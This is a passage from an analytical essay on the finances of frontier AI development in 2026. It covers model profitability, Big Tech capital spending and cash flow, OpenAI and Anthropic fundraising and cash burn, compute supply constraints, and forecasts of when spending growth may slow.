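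GPT-5 is the one case that outsiders have worked through in detail. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* estimates that in GPT-5's four months as OpenAI's main model, its gross profit did not cover what OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before launch. *Inside OpenAI's unit economics* (2026), a repost of the same analysis, likens frontier models to infrastructure that depreciates rapidly, and notes that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken the GPT-5 base model within three months. Epoch adds that GPT-5 may still have been a good investment, because some of the research will help later models and a visibly better model attracts customers and funding.

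Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the economics of growing investment by treating each model as a separate business. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* examines his argument, which assumes that each model earns twice its training cost and that each new model costs ten times as much as the last. A developer that earns $200 million from a $100 million model while spending $1 billion on its successor reports a loss of $800 million, even though every model is profitable. But according to the essay, revenue may not reach twice the training cost if open models catch up within six months.

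Amodei's figures also show how much this growth depends on outside money. A developer that doubles its money on each model can pay for a next one that costs twice as much. If each model costs ten times as much as the last, investors have to supply the remaining 80 per cent of the next model's cost, and ten times that sum for the model after it. Profitable models therefore make exponential growth in investment attractive, but they can't pay for tenfold increases by themselves.

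Chips and buildings stay useful longer than models because a data centre can run each new model in turn. Google expects its servers to stay useful for six years and its data centres for seven to 40. But Epoch found that computing performance per dollar grows about 49 per cent a year. At that rate, new chips would offer about eleven times as much performance for the money after six years. If competition pushed rental prices down in step with these gains, six years of rent on a server would equal only 2.3 years at the opening price. A shortage of computing power would keep rents higher.

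### Spending and revenue in 2026

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta had capital expenditure of about $410 billion in 2025. Most of the recent growth has gone into data centres and their equipment. In January 2026 the companies planned to spend at least $640 billion that year, and by spring about $725 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their plans at $720 to $745 billion in July and $720 to $740 billion at the end of October. The October range is about 1.8 times the 2025 total.

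The next table compares growth rates. The figures for capital spending and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, come from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the *Financial Times*. Those for Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses come from Chittum (2026), *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. The figures for the four companies' cash from operations come from a Turkish news article, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026).

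| Measure | Period compared with a year earlier | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, four companies | Third quarter of 2026 | 1.8-fold |
| Cash from operations, four companies | First nine months of 2026 | 1.2-fold |
| AWS revenue | Third quarter of 2026 | 1.4-fold |
| Microsoft Azure revenue | Third quarter of 2026 | 1.5-fold |
| Google Cloud revenue | Third quarter of 2026 | over 2-fold |
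| OpenAI's run rate | August 2026 | about 3-fold |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses | First nine months of 2026 | 4.3-fold |
| Anthropic's revenue | First nine months of 2026 | 13-fold |

AI developers' revenue is growing faster than the capital spending, but from a much smaller base. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of about $121 billion in September, a sixth of what the four companies plan to spend this year. Revenue needn't match spending each year, since the equipment lasts for years and also supports search, advertising and ordinary cloud computing. It is fairer to compare revenue with depreciation, the yearly loss in value as equipment ages. Google says about 65 per cent of its spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking, and the rest on data centres. If all four companies split $730 billion that way, and the servers and networking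 lasted six years and the data centres 20, spending in 2026 alone would add about $92 billion a year to their costs for the next six years.

Capital spending has also caught up with cash from operations. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies invested $496.7 billion of the $498 billion their operations brought in. In the same period of 2025, they invested $257.4 billion of $401.7 billion. Alphabet and Meta, which spent more than $66 billion on share buybacks in those nine months of 2025, have stopped buying back shares. If capital spending keeps growing faster than cash from operations, the companies will have to get the difference from reserves, lenders or shareholders.

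Companies have already turned to lenders. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Shareholders seem less willing than before to support the spending. Four of these companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their third-quarter results. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 per cent, though its search business had also slowed. Microsoft was the only one of the four with positive free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) in the quarter, and its shares rose after it reported.

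Three weeks later, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest share offering ever, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports. Its shares rose by more than 34 per cent on the first day. Investors are evidently still willing to fund AI, though perhaps not every AI company.

Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic has commitments of about $900 billion, mostly for computing, with about half due by the end of 2030. That averages over $100 billion a year, compared with a revenue run rate of $81 billion in October, so slower growth could cause trouble even if revenue never fell. Mowshowitz is less worried, because the company had $131 billion in hand before the offering and he expects it to need more computing power than it has ordered.

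OpenAI has also raised the compute spending it tells investors to expect, from about $600 billion in February to $856 billion by July, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. It forecast that it would spend $278 billion more than it took in between 2026 and 2030. By December it expected this cash burn to be $45 billion in 2026, roughly 80 per cent above its earlier forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It burned $8 billion in 2025.

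OpenAI expects to burn $40 billion in 2027 while tripling its revenue to $105 billion, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Adding burn to revenue roughly gives its total spending, about $80 billion in 2026 and $145 billion in 2027. This is a 1.8-fold increase, the same as for the four technology companies. If revenue only doubled, OpenAI would have to burn $75 billion instead of $40 billion to maintain that spending.

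Raising such sums may be getting harder. OpenAI has cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised about $15 billion, according to the *Financial Times*, cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026). But it had over $100 billion in reserve at the end of September, so it isn't about to run out of money.

### Power, chips and delivery times

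A data centre needs processors, memory chips, a building and a grid connection, and a shortage of any one delays the rest. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late, though its finance chief told analysts that demand still exceeded supply. Alphabet has signed multi-year agreements for equipment, leases and energy, and its future purchase commitments total $924 billion.

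By Friar's figures, OpenAI earned about $10 billion a year for each gigawatt of computing capacity. If that ratio stayed the same, the $105 billion of revenue OpenAI forecasts for 2027 would require about 10 gigawatts, over five times its capacity in 2025.

Shortages can also make investment look more productive than it is. OpenAI says its hardware costs have risen to unprecedented levels. If hardware prices rose 20 per cent in a year (an invented figure), 1.8 times the spending would buy only 1.5 times as much hardware. Spending would keep growing exponentially, as Altman expects, while the resources in his first observation grew more slowly.

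The evidence on shortages is mixed. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. By early December, The Information was reporting unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. If that continues, companies may find it harder to sell new computing power than to get chips.

### How long the growth might last

If the four companies' spending kept growing 1.8-fold a year, it would reach about $7.7 trillion in 2030, or 6 to 7 per cent of last year's world output of $118 trillion. Growth at that rate can't last long unless AI makes the world economy much larger. Altman says only that he sees no reason for it to stop "in the near future", which is compatible with a slowdown before 2030.

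Those who expect spending to keep rising mostly disagree about the pace. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, about 1.4 times their 2026 plan. Bank of America's highest estimate for the large data-centre operators is $1,163 billion, about 1.6 times that plan, though it may cover more companies. Both figures would mean slower growth than in 2026. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, plans a much steeper increase, from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027.

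Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors could afford far more compute but won't buy it all at once. They will invest, see what the resulting product earns, and then decide on the next investment. Each round takes longer than the last because larger projects take longer to build. If every round is ten times the size of the previous one, spending grows tenfold a year when a round takes one year, but only 3.2-fold a year when it takes two. Growth would slow as rounds lengthen even if every round were very profitable.

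A forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, so another increase as large as that of the six years after ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years. Toby Ord predicted that AI progress would slow appreciably from 2027, though this is sometimes read as a forecast about investment. Progress and investment could slow at different times. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* argues that better methods and chips could keep improving models after spending levels off, and competition could keep companies spending after progress slows.

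Fitzgerald's forecast of a trillion dollars assumes that the industry doesn't deliberately slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026 for safety reasons, and the essay's economic argument doesn't cover such pauses. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that after Anthropic's share offering, Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems, taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe.
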